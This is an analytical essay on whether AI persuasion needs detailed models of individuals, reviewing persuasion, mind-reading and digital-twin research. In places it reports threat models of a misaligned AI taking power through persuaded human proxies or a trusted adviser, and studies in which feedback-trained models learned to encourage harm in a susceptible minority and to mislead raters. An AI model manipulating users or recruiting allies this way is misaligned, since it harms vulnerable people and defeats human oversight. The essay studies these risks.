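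*Slightly super persuasion will do* answers that luck matters less to a persuader who can wait and make many attempts. Lenin failed for years until he found his opportunity in a war. An AI could also be patient, and it could back many ambitious people at once and drop those who made no progress. We can't tell how much of Lenin's success was due to skill, because nobody can rerun his career in another country. Skill is much easier to test in an AI, since researchers can have the same system try to persuade thousands of people of many different things and see whether it keeps succeeding.

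### A hundred types of person

Advertisers, political campaigns and religions already adapt their messages to different groups. One conjecture is that people are similar enough in what persuades them that distinguishing more than about 100 types would add little, though that number is a guess with no data behind it. If so, an AI that knew Ann's type could persuade her almost as well as one that had studied her for years.

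Making the types finer would be easy. Twenty yes-or-no questions define more than a million types. A system with a billion users would have about a thousand people of each type on average, so it could learn by trial which arguments tend to work on each type. With types that narrow, knowing Ann's type starts to become hard to distinguish from knowing Ann. But the extra types might not help. A hundred general profiles would miss much of the question-specific opinion that Ahn and colleagues measured, but a persuader might not be able to use what the profiles miss. Researchers could test this by sorting people into 10, 100 and then 10,000 types and writing messages for each type. If the conjecture is right, the messages should stop improving at around 100 types, and a message written for Ann alone should do no better.

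The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, who is generally sceptical about AI persuasion, thinks any gain over existing persuaders would come from personalisation. In *AGI disagreements and misconceptions* (Wiblin and Rodriguez, 2025), he says the philosopher Peter Singer would probably persuade many more of his readers if he could talk to each of them and answer their objections. That is an advantage over a book, but it would only require Singer to listen to the objections, which is ordinary folk psychology. Mercier also sees a drawback to personalisation, because people pass on arguments that convince them, and an argument that appeals to only one person is unlikely to spread further.

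### Whether people would adapt

A software flaw works on every copy until someone fixes it, but people become suspicious when they notice something strange, and institutions push back against anyone who gains influence too quickly. *Slightly super persuasion will do* reports this argument from a friend of its author, who thinks that power is mostly an efficient market, in which rivals soon close off any easy advantage. For example, Wiblin expects people to learn that a claim isn't true just because it appears on video, as they learned long ago about writing. Mercier adds that attention is the scarce resource. Anyone can pay a writer a few thousand dollars for an opinion piece, but getting more than a few hundred people to read it costs far more, and an AI that writes a thousand such pieces doesn't solve that problem.

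These arguments are strongest when the persuader is a stranger who is obviously trying to persuade. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* instead describes an adviser that people consult all day and that is nearly always right. They have good reason to trust it, their colleagues trust it too, and anyone who insists on checking everything falls behind. No orator has ever been in that position with even one listener, let alone millions. A false claim from this adviser would arrive among hundreds of true ones, with nothing to distinguish it. The adviser also already has people's attention, which Mercier says is scarce.

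Researchers can measure how far people adapt by repeating the same persuasion experiment every year and seeing whether the effect shrinks as people get used to AI. A trusted AI adviser is harder to study this way, because trust takes months or years to build and a typical experiment is over in an hour. Such an adviser would also have the long record of conversation that a granular model would need, but it could mislead people even without that model, because they had stopped checking what it told them.

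## The view that influence needs no detailed model of the person

People who hold the third view think an AI can influence people without a detailed model of each one, even if it isn't a trusted adviser. They think it can do this with a rough model of how most people respond, feedback on what works, and many attempts. If they're right, the dispute over detailed models matters less than it seems, because a campaign that needs 10,000 signatures can succeed without persuading any particular person.

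An AI is much more likely to recruit someone if it can approach many people. Suppose it has a 1% chance of recruiting each person, and one person's answer doesn't affect another's. If it approaches 300 people, it has about a 95% chance of recruiting at least one. If it needs one particular prison guard, its chance is still 1%, and a guard who refuses may be harder to persuade a second time.

### A small edge and well-chosen allies

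*Slightly super persuasion will do* applies this reasoning to political power. It argues that a superintelligence working through human proxies could take over a country with only the persuasive skill of a charismatic human leader, since Lenin and Hitler took power with no more than that. Twentieth-century dictators could order their subjects to build whatever weapons and infrastructure they wanted, and the author thinks an AI with that much power could eventually do without people.

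The author expects followers to be easy to find, but the essay's own comparison with religion gives less reason to think so. Religions have grown mostly through high birth rates, conquest and official adoption, because adults already hold competing beliefs and are hard to convert. The author replies that people would be easier to convert to a god who answers prayers, and that some chatbot users already act in the AI's interest even though this harms them greatly. But the author concedes that these users are probably more mentally ill than average, and people whose lives are falling apart would be bad at organising a coup.

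A reply to the essay describes a more modest route. A likeable AI, which need not be very clever, wins the affection of several talented people and gets them to work together. They might introduce it to a politician who normally avoids computers, or discredit its opponents. The contributor thinks that five slightly above-average people with different skills, who trust each other through the AI, could achieve a great deal. To bring them together, the AI would have to know what each of them can do and roughly what they want, which is ordinary folk psychology. The contributor thinks young professionals would be the most useful allies but may be harder to win over. This is only one person's impression, based on having seen mostly older people fall in love with chatbots.

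The essay's other suggestion is to persuade the head of an AI company, whose models write code that runs almost everywhere and who can reach nearly a billion users. This fits the third view less well, because there are only a few such people and an AI that fails with one doesn't have 299 others to try. The author expects them to be easy targets because they already believe AI will turn out well and are biased towards things they helped to create. Those traits might predict that a chief executive would listen sympathetically, but they are a poor guide to whether he would hand over control of the company.

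A small edge is also worth less if everyone has it. Another reply is that anyone seeking power competes with everyone else who wants it. If persuasive AI were widely available, more people would compete and power might end up more evenly spread.

### Steering choices with a model of people in general

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, tested experimentally whether a coarse model is enough to steer people. Their method had three steps:

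1. They trained a neural network to predict people's next choice in a simple task from their earlier choices and the results.
2. They trained a second system, the adversary, to steer this simulated person towards a target by controlling what happened in the task.
3. They used the adversary on new participants.

In the first task, participants chose between two squares 100 times, and a smiley or sad face showed whether they had won a cent. Before each choice, the adversary set which squares would pay. It had to give each square exactly 25 rewards over the session, so it couldn't make one square pay more often overall. The predictive network was trained on data from 484 people. The adversary steered 157 new participants into choosing the target square 70% of the time, against a baseline of 50%.

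It did this mainly by placing rewards on the target when the participant was likely to choose it, and using up the other square's rewards when the participant was unlikely to choose that one. Some people tended to return to the target right after trying the other square and finding no reward. For them, the adversary put the other square's reward on the next turn, when they would miss it.

The second task tested self-control. Over 350 trials, participants had to press the space bar when they saw a common shape and not press it when they saw a rare one, which appeared 10% of the time. The adversary received no information about the participant and could only choose when the rare shapes appeared. It had been developed using data from 770 people, and it put more of the rare shapes towards the end, when people had become more careless. The 139 new participants made 11.7 errors on average, compared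 with 9.5 when the order was random.

In the third task, participants received 20 units in each of ten rounds and could invest any amount with a partner. The experimenters tripled the investment, and the partner decided how much to return. An adversary trained to maximise its own earnings learned from 232 people who had played against random repayments, then played the partner against 209 new participants. It repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than the random repayments had. Another adversary, trained to equalise the two sides' earnings, narrowed the gap between them when it played with 155 other participants.

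None of this required a detailed model of each person. The predictive network had the same settings for everybody and represented each participant with a few numbers, which it updated after every choice. Dezfouli and colleagues used ten numbers in the task with the squares, eight in the self-control task and three in the investment task. If Ann and Ben had made the same choices and seen the same results, the network would have made the same predictions about both, even if they were thinking differently.

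The model of people in general did have to be reasonably good, though. When Dezfouli and colleagues tested an adversary designed for a standard learning algorithm on their simulated humans, it got them to choose the target only 58% of the time. The adversary trained on those simulated humans got them to choose it 76% of the time.

A good rule of thumb can apparently do as well as the trained network. Dan and Loewenstein introduced the task with the squares in *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (2019), where they launched a competition to find out whether mathematical models of choice or ordinary psychological principles influence people better. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes an entry based on the idea that people like regularity. The algorithm rewarded every second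 choice of the target, then every third, and so on. It broke off the pattern whenever the participant strayed. The 262 participants chose the target 69.8% of the time, almost exactly the rate Dezfouli and colleagues achieved in a separate experiment.

The competition also included fixed schedules, which did not depend on what the participant did. *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models*, the report on the competition's schedules, found that the best fixed schedule was one built on a mathematical model of choice. It came within about five percentage points of the pattern algorithm, so it achieved roughly three quarters of that algorithm's shift away from 50% without any information about the individual.

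### Trial and error on a large population

A system can also find out what works by trying things on people and keeping whatever succeeds. In a split test, a company shows one version of a message to some randomly chosen users and another version to others. Suppose 2.0% of people sign a petition after the first version and 2.2% after the second. With 1,000 people in each group, that is about 20 signatures against 22, a difference that chance could easily produce or reverse. With 100,000 in each group, it is about 2,000 against 2,200, a difference that chance would rarely produce. The company can then use the better version without knowing why it is better.

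The choice competition itself worked partly like this. According to Shani-Narkiss and colleagues, the organisers sent more participants to the schedules that were performing better, so that they learned most about those. A recommender system, which chooses the next video or post for each user, does something similar continuously. It may learn that people who watched two particular videos tend to stay for a third. The system needn't represent why they stay, which might be loneliness or boredom.

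Dezfouli and colleagues judged it unfeasible to train their adversary directly on people, because people respond slowly and the training takes a very large number of attempts, so they used a simulation instead. A company with hundreds of millions of users can make far more attempts, at least for decisions that people make often and quickly.

An AI can also make several attempts within one conversation. In experiments by Moore and colleagues, OpenAI's model o3 usually didn't ask people what they knew or wanted. When it tried to change people's real preferences without seeing their survey answers, it asked an average of 0.6 such questions and disclosed about five facts per game. Human persuaders disclosed about half as many facts and did no better, succeeding in 37% of games compared with 43% for o3.

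Larger experiments with newer models show the same pattern. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that AI systems shifted attitudes 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. When they made the AI write short messages at human speed, it did no better than coached debaters. One possible explanation is that a persuader who makes more claims is more likely to hit on one that a particular listener finds convincing, without knowing beforehand which one that is. But the results would look the same if every claim helped a little, or if people took a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case.

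### Recognising a susceptible minority

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that trial and error can also teach a language model to treat some people differently. They started with a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which its developers had already trained to behave safely. The model talked with simulated users, who gave its replies a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Training then made approved replies more likely and disapproved ones less likely, and the cycle repeated.

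In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs or violence. Most approved of sensible advice, but a minority approved of encouragement. Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

Sorting people into two types is enough for this. The model has to detect cues that separate the two groups and learn which kind of reply each group rewards. What it learns from one susceptible user applies to all the others, so it doesn't need a long history of any of them. It could exploit Ann in its first conversation with her, based only on how much she sounded like the others.

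The researchers had made the susceptible users fairly easy to distinguish from the rest. They had another language model write the users' backgrounds, and told it to suggest that susceptible users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent. The effect persisted in a version that didn't describe the susceptible users as gullible. But language models also played the users and supplied the ratings, so a tactic that won approval in the experiment might not work on a person. The study is good evidence that this kind of training can lead a model to find a susceptible group, if one exists and is recognisable from what its members write, but much weaker evidence about how many real people are susceptible or how easy they are to recognise.

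Repeating the experiment with real users would mean encouraging vulnerable people to harm themselves. Williams and colleagues instead cite Wen and colleagues, who studied less dangerous tasks and found that training models on human ratings led them to mislead the raters about factual and coding questions. The raters were paid annotators, and a model normally has no information about them, so it could learn only tricks that work on raters in general.

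In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users excessively, and later said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. This supports the claim that feedback from real users can push a model towards pleasing them at their expense. The flattery was general, though, so the case doesn't show that the model had learned to single out a susceptible group.

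### Average effects and named individuals

The experiments with real participants are narrow. In the task with the squares, each reward was worth a cent, and the adversary controlled everything people could learn about the two options, whereas someone choosing a pension or a political party can ask a friend or read a newspaper. The participants also had little reason to resist, since those whom the pattern algorithm steered won about as much as they would have by choosing at random. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues mention a meta-analysis in which the average effect of nudges (small changes in how a choice is presented) was close to zero after correcting for journals' tendency to publish successes. They reply that many details of their own algorithm were arbitrary and that a better design could have a larger effect. That is plausible for their task, but it doesn't answer the worry that steering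 works less well outside the laboratory.

Even a large average effect can leave an influencer with little control over any one person. Participants in the study by Shani-Narkiss and colleagues chose the target 70% of the time on average, and the reported effect size implies that their individual rates had a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points. If the rates followed a bell curve, about one participant in eight chose the target less than half the time. An advertiser might be very pleased with that result, but someone who needed a particular participant to choose the target on a particular turn would still fail often.

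The same is true of persuasion by conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 48% of people who at first opposed the position the AI argued for ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% for the different groups of human persuaders. The AI still failed to win over most opponents. To do much better with a named opponent, a persuader would probably need to know something about that person. In the experiment by Moore and colleagues on people's real preferences, o3 succeeded in 94% of games when it could see the target's survey answers and 43% when it couldn't. The two conditions had only 18 and 23 games, and the difference was not significant under looser rules for which games to count. If the difference is real, a few survey answers helped a lot, though they are far from a detailed model of the person.

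An average can also hide strong influence over a few people. Williams and colleagues found that when only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible, the trained model scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, so those scores alone would not have revealed its effect on the minority.

The remaining difficulty is slow feedback. A recommender system can record within minutes whether someone watched a video. A persuader who wants a minister to cancel a treaty may wait months for a result, and can't try again with the same minister in the same circumstances. The persuader could instead optimise something that can be measured sooner, such as how long people keep talking, or use a reward model, which predicts people's reactions and can select persuasive replies without waiting for people to react. But keeping the minister talking may not make cancellation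 any more likely. Williams and colleagues tried training over conversations of up to ten steps and found it too unstable to produce much more harmful behaviour than training over one or two.

Even a direct measure of persuasion can mislead if taken too early. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's average effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9. A system that chose its messages by their immediate effect would mostly select for changes of mind that don't last.

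## How well people read and influence one another

Those who expect AI to deliver only better folk psychology think the best human judges may already be close to the limit of how well anyone can be read. How close they are depends partly on how accurately people read each other, which psychologists have tested by asking people to guess each other's thoughts, opinions, lies and choices. People usually do better than chance, but by less than they expect.

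### Guessing what someone is thinking

The psychologist William Ickes developed a direct test of what he calls empathic accuracy, the ability to infer another person's thoughts and feelings from moment to moment. He described it in an interview with Bye (2011):

1. Two people talk in a laboratory while a camera records them.
2. Each watches the recording alone, stops it wherever they remember having a thought or feeling, and writes down what it was.
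3. Each watches it again. This time it stops where the partner remembered having a thought or feeling, and they guess what it was.
4. Independent judges compare each guess with what the partner wrote.

In *Empathic Accuracy and Observed Demand Behavior in Couples*, judges compared each guess with what the partner had written, giving 2 points for essentially the same content, 1 for similar content and 0 for anything else. The score is the percentage of possible points. Suppose Ben writes that he was worried Ann would notice he hadn't read the book they were discussing. Ann gets 2 points if she guesses exactly that, and might get 1 if she guesses that he was nervous. A score of 20% on ten guesses could mean two 2-point guesses and eight misses, or four 1-point guesses and six misses.

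Ickes says strangers score about 20% on average and close friends about 30%, with married couples the same or slightly higher. The psychologist Nicholas Epley quotes him in *Misunderstanding What Others Think, Believe, Feel, and Want* as giving 35% for close friends and married couples. People who know only the general theme of the conversation and some stereotypes about the other person score about 5%. But couples don't always do better than strangers. Men in the couples study scored 20.33% on their partners' thoughts.

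Hardly anyone scores above about 60%. Ickes suggests that evolution kept people from reading each other perfectly, because someone fully aware of everyone else's needs might neglect their own children, but he admits he doesn't know how to test this. Simpler explanations are that people don't say everything they think, and that when they watch the recording they may misremember what they were thinking, in which case even a correct guess would lose points.

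Most of what people get right about one another's minds comes from listening. *It Is Hard to Read Minds without Words* (Hodges and Kezer, 2021) describes two earlier studies in which people who only heard a recording did about as well as people who also saw it. People who read a transcript did worse than those who heard the words, but better than those who watched without sound.

Hodges and Kezer asked 326 White American students to guess the thoughts of men from the Middle East in recorded interviews. Guesses that stayed closer to what the man was saying aloud were more accurate. More stereotypical guesses were also more accurate, although the researchers had expected stereotypes to mislead the students. An earlier study found the same for guesses about new mothers, who were often thinking about how tired they were and how much they loved their babies. Someone could guess these thoughts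 correctly without knowing anything about the particular mother.

People who are reliably good at guessing others' thoughts are also hard to find. *Reading Between the Minds* found that accuracy varied more with which thought people were guessing than with who was guessing or whose thought it was. Hodges, Kezer and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Actual and Presumed Links between Accurately Inferring Contents of Other People's Minds*, conclude that the evidence for a stable individual skill is weak. They also found few ways to improve accuracy, except possibly telling people how well they did. Ickes says that such feedback raised accuracy for a particular person by about 10% in a single session. This somewhat supports Sotala's suggestion that people read each other poorly partly because they rarely find out when they are wrong.

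### What couples know about each other

A partner might predict stable opinions and preferences better than passing thoughts. Swann and Gill (1997), in *Confidence and Accuracy in Person Perception*, recruited 80 dating couples but excluded some, mainly those who lived together, which left 57 for most analyses. One partner answered questionnaires about themselves. The other predicted the answers, said how confident they were, and estimated how many predictions were exactly right.

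| Subject of the questionnaire | Right by chance | Actually right | Believed right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-esteem | 20% | 44% | 66% |
| Abilities and attractiveness | 10% | 30% | 52% |
| Enjoyment of activities | 14% | 29% | 59% |

Some of this accuracy came from knowing what people are generally like. To estimate how much, Swann and Gill compared each person's predictions with the answers of a randomly chosen member of the opposite sex. For enjoyment of activities, the average correlation was 0.28 with the random person and 0.57 with the real partner. For self-esteem, the correlations were 0.49 and 0.59, so knowing the partner added much less.

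A fourth questionnaire covered sexual history. On all four, people who were more involved in the relationship were more confident, but their predictions did not match the pattern of their partner's answers any more closely. People in longer relationships were more confident only about sexual history. They also seemed somewhat more accurate about it, but with 46 couples that could have been chance.

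Swann and Gill also followed 40 college roommates who had been strangers at the start of term. After six weeks, their average confidence had risen from 63% to 70%, but their accuracy had not risen significantly. A study this small could easily have missed a modest improvement.

Swann and Gill think confidence grows because people form a richer picture of their partner, whether or not the details are relevant. Someone who knows that their partner goes to church and gives to charity may feel surer that the partner has had few lovers, although the facts may be unrelated. A model built from years of someone's messages could mislead in the same way, because detail is convincing even when it doesn't improve prediction.

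Partners may also prefer not to know some things. According to *The Interpersonal ELIZA Effect* (2026), they read each other less accurately when a correct reading would threaten the relationship. An AI with no stake in the relationship wouldn't have this reason to misread them.

Questionnaires may understate how well people know each other in the ways that matter to their relationship. In *On What It Means to Know Someone*, Gill and Swann (2004) found that group members agreed more about how a member behaved in situations familiar to the group than in unfamiliar ones. They argue that people mainly learn what a relationship requires them to know. For example, a colleague may know how Ann reacts to a missed deadline but not whether she likes board games.

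Even so, people often have a fair idea of what a group thinks of them overall, but almost no idea which members think well of them. Epley describes a set of studies in which people predicted how members of their group would rate them on qualities such as intelligence and friendliness. Their predictions correlated at 0.55 with the group's average rating, but at only 0.13 with individual members' ratings.

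### Imagining and asking

People are often advised to put themselves in the other person's shoes. *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) reports 25 experiments testing whether this helps. In the first 15, participants judged strangers, for example by naming the emotion on a face or deciding whether a smile was fake. Those told to imagine the other person's perspective did slightly worse than those who weren't, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. In the next nine, participants predicted the tastes and opinions of partners or strangers, and imagining their perspective made almost no difference on average.

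The last experiment compared imagining a partner's views with asking about them. In each of 104 couples, one partner predicted the other's answers to 20 opinion questions on a seven-point scale. Random guessing would get about 2.9 exactly right. People who used whatever method they liked averaged 4.9. Those who first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life averaged 3.95, which was not reliably different from the first group. Those who spent the five minutes asking their partner about the 20 statements averaged 8.6.

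Asking naturally helped, since these participants had just heard the answers. They still missed more than half because they had to turn "I mostly agree" into an exact number. The couples had been together for ten years on average, yet five minutes of questions helped them more than anything they already knew. Participants who could ask about only half of the statements gained roughly half as much. The researchers had chosen largely unrelated opinions, so the answers to one half should have been little help with the other.

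Asking didn't make people much better at judging their own accuracy. Those who chose their own method thought they had 12.6 answers right, and those who asked about every statement thought they had 14.8.

Eyal and colleagues also mention an earlier study in which married couples would have predicted each other's preferences better if they had assumed that their partner always agreed with them. This matters when comparing an AI's predictions with a spouse's, because a person's own opinions can be a very good guide to those of someone they chose to marry, even without any insight into how that person thinks.

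### Spotting liars and predicting cooperation

Reading someone is harder when they have a reason to mislead. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents, in which 24,483 people without special training or equipment judged whether strangers were lying. They were right 54% of the time, compared with the 50% that guessing would usually give. They correctly identified 61% of true statements but only 47% of lies, because they tended to believe people. They did better with lies they could hear than with lies they could only see.

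Experience doesn't seem to help people detect lies. *Lie defectives*, in Science News, reports a further analysis by Bond and DePaulo in which experienced judges did no better than novices. The best individual scores were about 75%, but with so many people taking the tests, some would have scored that high by guessing.

These studies mostly leave out the ways people catch liars in ordinary life, such as checking the story with someone else or finding a receipt. They are good evidence that people can't tell much from a stranger's manner, but weaker evidence about how often lies succeed. An AI with access to someone's messages and calendar might detect many more lies than a person could, but it would do so by checking facts rather than modelling the person's mind.

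People do somewhat better at predicting whether a stranger will cooperate. The economist Robert Frank and the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested this in 1993 with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $2, and if both defect, each gets $1. If only one defects, the defector gets $3 and the other gets nothing. Each player therefore earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, and has a reason to appear cooperative beforehand.

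Frank and his colleagues had 99 students talk in groups of three for half an hour, knowing that the game would follow. Each student then predicted what the other two would do. Students defected 26% of the time overall, but 57% of the time when another player had predicted it, so they had clearly learned something about each other. However, their predictions were right about 76% of the time, and someone who had never met them could have been right 74% of the time by predicting that everyone would cooperate.

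Later results are mixed but positive overall. Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), in *We can see inside*, combined three new studies with three earlier ones, for a total of 1,368 predictions. In the first new study, participants did no better than chance. Across all six, people predicted each other's choices better than chance after talking for 10 to 30 minutes.

### Why daily life still runs smoothly

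Although people are this bad at reading each other, they manage to run offices and raise families together, partly because situations and roles make much of their behaviour predictable. A diner can order from a waiter without knowing what the waiter is thinking.

Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini (2016), in *Social surplus determines cooperation rates in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested four versions of the game that differed only in how much the players earned if both cooperated. As that amount rose, the proportion who cooperated rose from 23% to 60%, and the players' expectations of cooperation rose too. An observer who knew the payoffs could have predicted much of this change without meeting the players, but not which of them would cooperate.

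People's thoughts are also easier to guess when a conversation is structured. Ickes describes research at Ghent University in which people diagnosed with Asperger's syndrome were less accurate than others at inferring thoughts from recorded conversations. The gap was smaller when the conversation was more structured. His examples of structure are an interview with prepared questions and a game with rules.

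The other reason is that people tell each other what they are going to do. If Ann says she has a dentist's appointment at three on Tuesday, a colleague can predict where she will be more confidently than any personality test would justify. This works because most people are usually honest about such things. If one statement in ten is a lie, someone who believes everything will be right 90% of the time, while someone who judges statements at the rates Bond and DePaulo found will be right only about 60% of the time. People are probably more suspicious in a laboratory, where they know that many of the statements are lies, but the example shows why it usually makes sense to believe what people say.

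People can also correct mistakes as they go. If Ben thinks Ann is angry when she is only tired, he can ask her. The tests above mostly prevent this, so they measure how well people infer things from what they have already seen and heard, not how well they can get to know someone who is willing to answer.

### How people influence each other

Most attempts to persuade large numbers of people have little effect. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine of their own. The experiments compared voters contacted by campaigns, for example by post, by phone or at the door, with similar voters who weren't contacted. Their best estimate was that contact had, on average, no effect on which candidate people chose in a general election. Contact months before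 an election sometimes changed people's views at first, but the effect had usually disappeared by election day.

Campaigns did better in a few unusual cases. During a 2008 Senate race in Oregon, campaigners identified voters who supported abortion rights and told them that the sitting senator did not. The campaigners needed to know only one relevant opinion of each voter, far less than a detailed model of that voter's mind.

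Political advertisements have similarly small effects. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck (2020) tested 49 of them on about 34,000 people in *The Small Effects of Political Advertising Are Small Regardless of Context, Message, Sender, or Receiver*. On average, an advertisement changed opinions of a candidate by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale, and the effect varied little between kinds of viewer.

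Conversation can change people's views much more, at least for a while, as the human persuaders showed in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. Their listeners had agreed to take part in a discussion, whereas a voter can throw a leaflet away. People are also likely to be more attached to a party than to their view on an unfamiliar policy.

A person in authority can strongly influence people without any insight into them. In Stanley Milgram's *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963), an experimenter told 40 men to give another man increasingly severe electric shocks, which were fake. Twenty-six continued to the highest level. When a participant hesitated, the experimenter used up to four prepared prompts, which were the same for everyone. In a later version, he gave his instructions by telephone, and only about a fifth of participants obeyed fully. He knew the participants equally well in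 both versions, so the difference must have come from his presence. Some participants later said they had doubted that the shocks were real, so the experiment may overstate how far people would go.

In close relationships, it is harder to tell whether one person influences the other through insight or because of the relationship itself. A husband may persuade his wife to move to another city because he knows which arguments matter to her. But she may also agree because she trusts him, or because refusing would mean living apart. The couples in Swann and Gill's study knew less about each other than they thought, which suggests that trust and dependence account for much of partners' influence, but the study didn't measure influence.

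A man can clearly frighten a woman into obeying him without understanding her, and Ickes's research suggests that some abusive husbands may do so. Abusive and non-abusive men watched recordings of women describing their marriage problems to a therapist. When a woman became distressed, the abusive men tended to feel contempt and were less accurate about what she was thinking. They tended to assume that women were always having critical thoughts about men. The women were not their wives, so the men may have read their own wives better.

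Some manipulators may still depend on insight. Ickes said in 2011 that researchers disagreed about whether psychopaths read other people unusually well, and that nobody yet had the data to settle it. To test more generally whether influence comes from knowing a person or from the relationship, researchers could give a stranger everything a spouse knows about someone and have both make the same request of that person. If the spouse still succeeded much more often, the relationship would explain the difference.

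### How AI compares with people at reading thoughts and feelings

Language models do well on written tests of understanding others. In *Heartificial Intelligence* (2025), the large models consistently beat people, including psychology students, at cognitive empathy, which is understanding what someone else thinks and feels. They scored lower than people on affective empathy, which is sharing the feeling. That weakness may matter little for reading people. *Inferential accuracy in classroom contexts* (2025) gives the example of a poker player who works out what an opponent is thinking in order to take his money.

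Other results are less favourable to AI. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a study in which GPT-4 showed the same pattern of cognitive and affective empathy as people but at a lower overall level. The survey also notes that psychologists designed these tests for humans and researchers have adapted them only superficially for AI. A language model may have learned from its training text which answers people usually give. GPT-4 is several generations old, so its lower scores are poor evidence about current systems.

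Groh (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, used 200 real conversations in which one person described a personal problem and another offered support. Experts, crowdworkers and language models judged how empathic the supportive replies were. The models came close to the experts' level of agreement and were more reliable than the crowdworkers. But recognising an empathic reply is different from knowing what the person with the problem was thinking but didn't say.

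Moore and colleagues distinguish associative from causal understanding, which helps to interpret these scores. Associative understanding means having learned which feelings usually go with which cues, while causal understanding means knowing how a person's beliefs and wants cause what they do. Moore and colleagues think that o3 relied on the associative kind while people used the causal kind. An observer needs only an association to infer that someone who has just lost their job is probably anxious. That inference would often earn points on a standard test, and sometimes on Ickes's test too.

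A fairer comparison would give an AI the same recordings as human participants and score its guesses against what the people in them wrote down. The participants should include both strangers and friends of the people recorded, because an AI that scored 30% would beat most strangers but only about match a close friend. Researchers could also vary whether the AI received the video, the sound or only a transcript. If it is like the human participants in the studies Hodges and Kezer describe, its accuracy would fall a little without the picture and much more without the words.

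## How well AI systems predict a particular person's answers and choices

Most tests of how well an AI system knows a particular person use questionnaires, because answers are much easier to score than thoughts. In 2015 Wu Youyou, Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell trained a statistical model to estimate people's Big Five personality scores from their Facebook Likes. The model's estimates correlated at 0.56 on average with their self-reported scores, compared with 0.49 for a friend's ratings. The model needed about 10 Likes to be more accurate than a work colleague and about 300 to be more accurate than a spouse.

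The result does not establish that computers know people better than their friends do, though it became famous as evidence for that claim. The model had learned from a very large number of other users how Likes correlate with questionnaire scores, and five trait scores describe anyone only coarsely. But the study did include a comparison with human judges, which most later studies lack, so those studies don't show whether a spouse would have done better than a digital twin.

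### Two hours of conversation

The most thorough test so far is the November 2026 version of the study by Park and colleagues. They recruited 1,052 US adults, and an AI interviewer with a synthetic voice talked to each of them for about two hours. The interviewer followed a script, written by other researchers, that began with the person's life story and went on to family, work, health, politics and money. It also made up about 80 follow-up questions per person. Participants then answered the core questions of the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes and circumstances, completed a Big Five personality questionnaire, played five games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

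The researchers gave Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 information about one participant at a time and asked it to answer as that person. It never saw the person's answer to the question it was predicting. The researchers removed 27 survey questions that nearly duplicated something in the interview script, leaving 150. Guessing the most common answer matched people less often than they matched themselves, and the last column below gives the share of that gap that each predictor closed.

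| Basis for the prediction | Correct answers | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | – |
| Most common answer to each question | 59.3% | 0% |
| Age, sex, race, party and ideology | 60.4% | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 50% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 67% |
| The same, with a model fine-tuned on other participants | 75.2% | 79% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

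Using five demographic facts was therefore almost no better than guessing the most common answer, while using the interview and survey answers together closed about two thirds of the gap. Dividing 72.8 by 79.5 instead gives 92%, which makes the result look better. The well-known 85% from the 2024 version of the study was calculated the same way, but with interviews alone and an older model, GPT-4o.

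Even two thirds may be slightly too high. The model predicted answers from the same round of the study as the survey answers it had read, whereas self-agreement compares answers given two weeks apart. When Park and colleagues scored the same predictions against the answers from two weeks later, 70.7% were correct. If guessing the most common answer was about as accurate in both rounds, the twins closed somewhat more than half the gap.

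Park and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on other participants' answers to the questions it would have to predict, which raised its accuracy from 69.0% to 75.2%. When they trained it the same way but gave it only demographics, it reached 62.2%, so it needed information about the individual to benefit much from the training. An ordinary statistical method that learned from about 840 other people's answers to each question reached 72.6%. With 200 people's answers, it got 69.8% right, about the same as Claude with the interview alone. A twin's main advantage over such methods is that it can answer a question that nobody else has answered yet.

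### Finding an answer and working one out

A twin can be right simply because the person already gave the answer in the interview. Park and colleagues had Claude search 200 of the interviews for the answer to each of the 150 questions. Participants had stated the answer outright for 10.5% of the questions, and had stated or implied it for 41.4%.

Some of the implied answers are easy to infer. For example, someone who has been on disability benefits for 17 years almost certainly has no supervisor at work. Others require a guess about how opinions go together, as when a participant describes herself as very progressive in almost every situation and the twin infers her view of the death penalty. In the interviews, participants stated or implied the answers to about 70% of questions about facts and behaviour, but only 26% of those about political attitudes. On questions whose answers Claude could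 not find or clearly infer, the interview twins were still about five percentage points more accurate than demographic ones, and the researchers don't know why. Claude's labels are approximate, since another model might count some of the implied answers as guesses, or the reverse.

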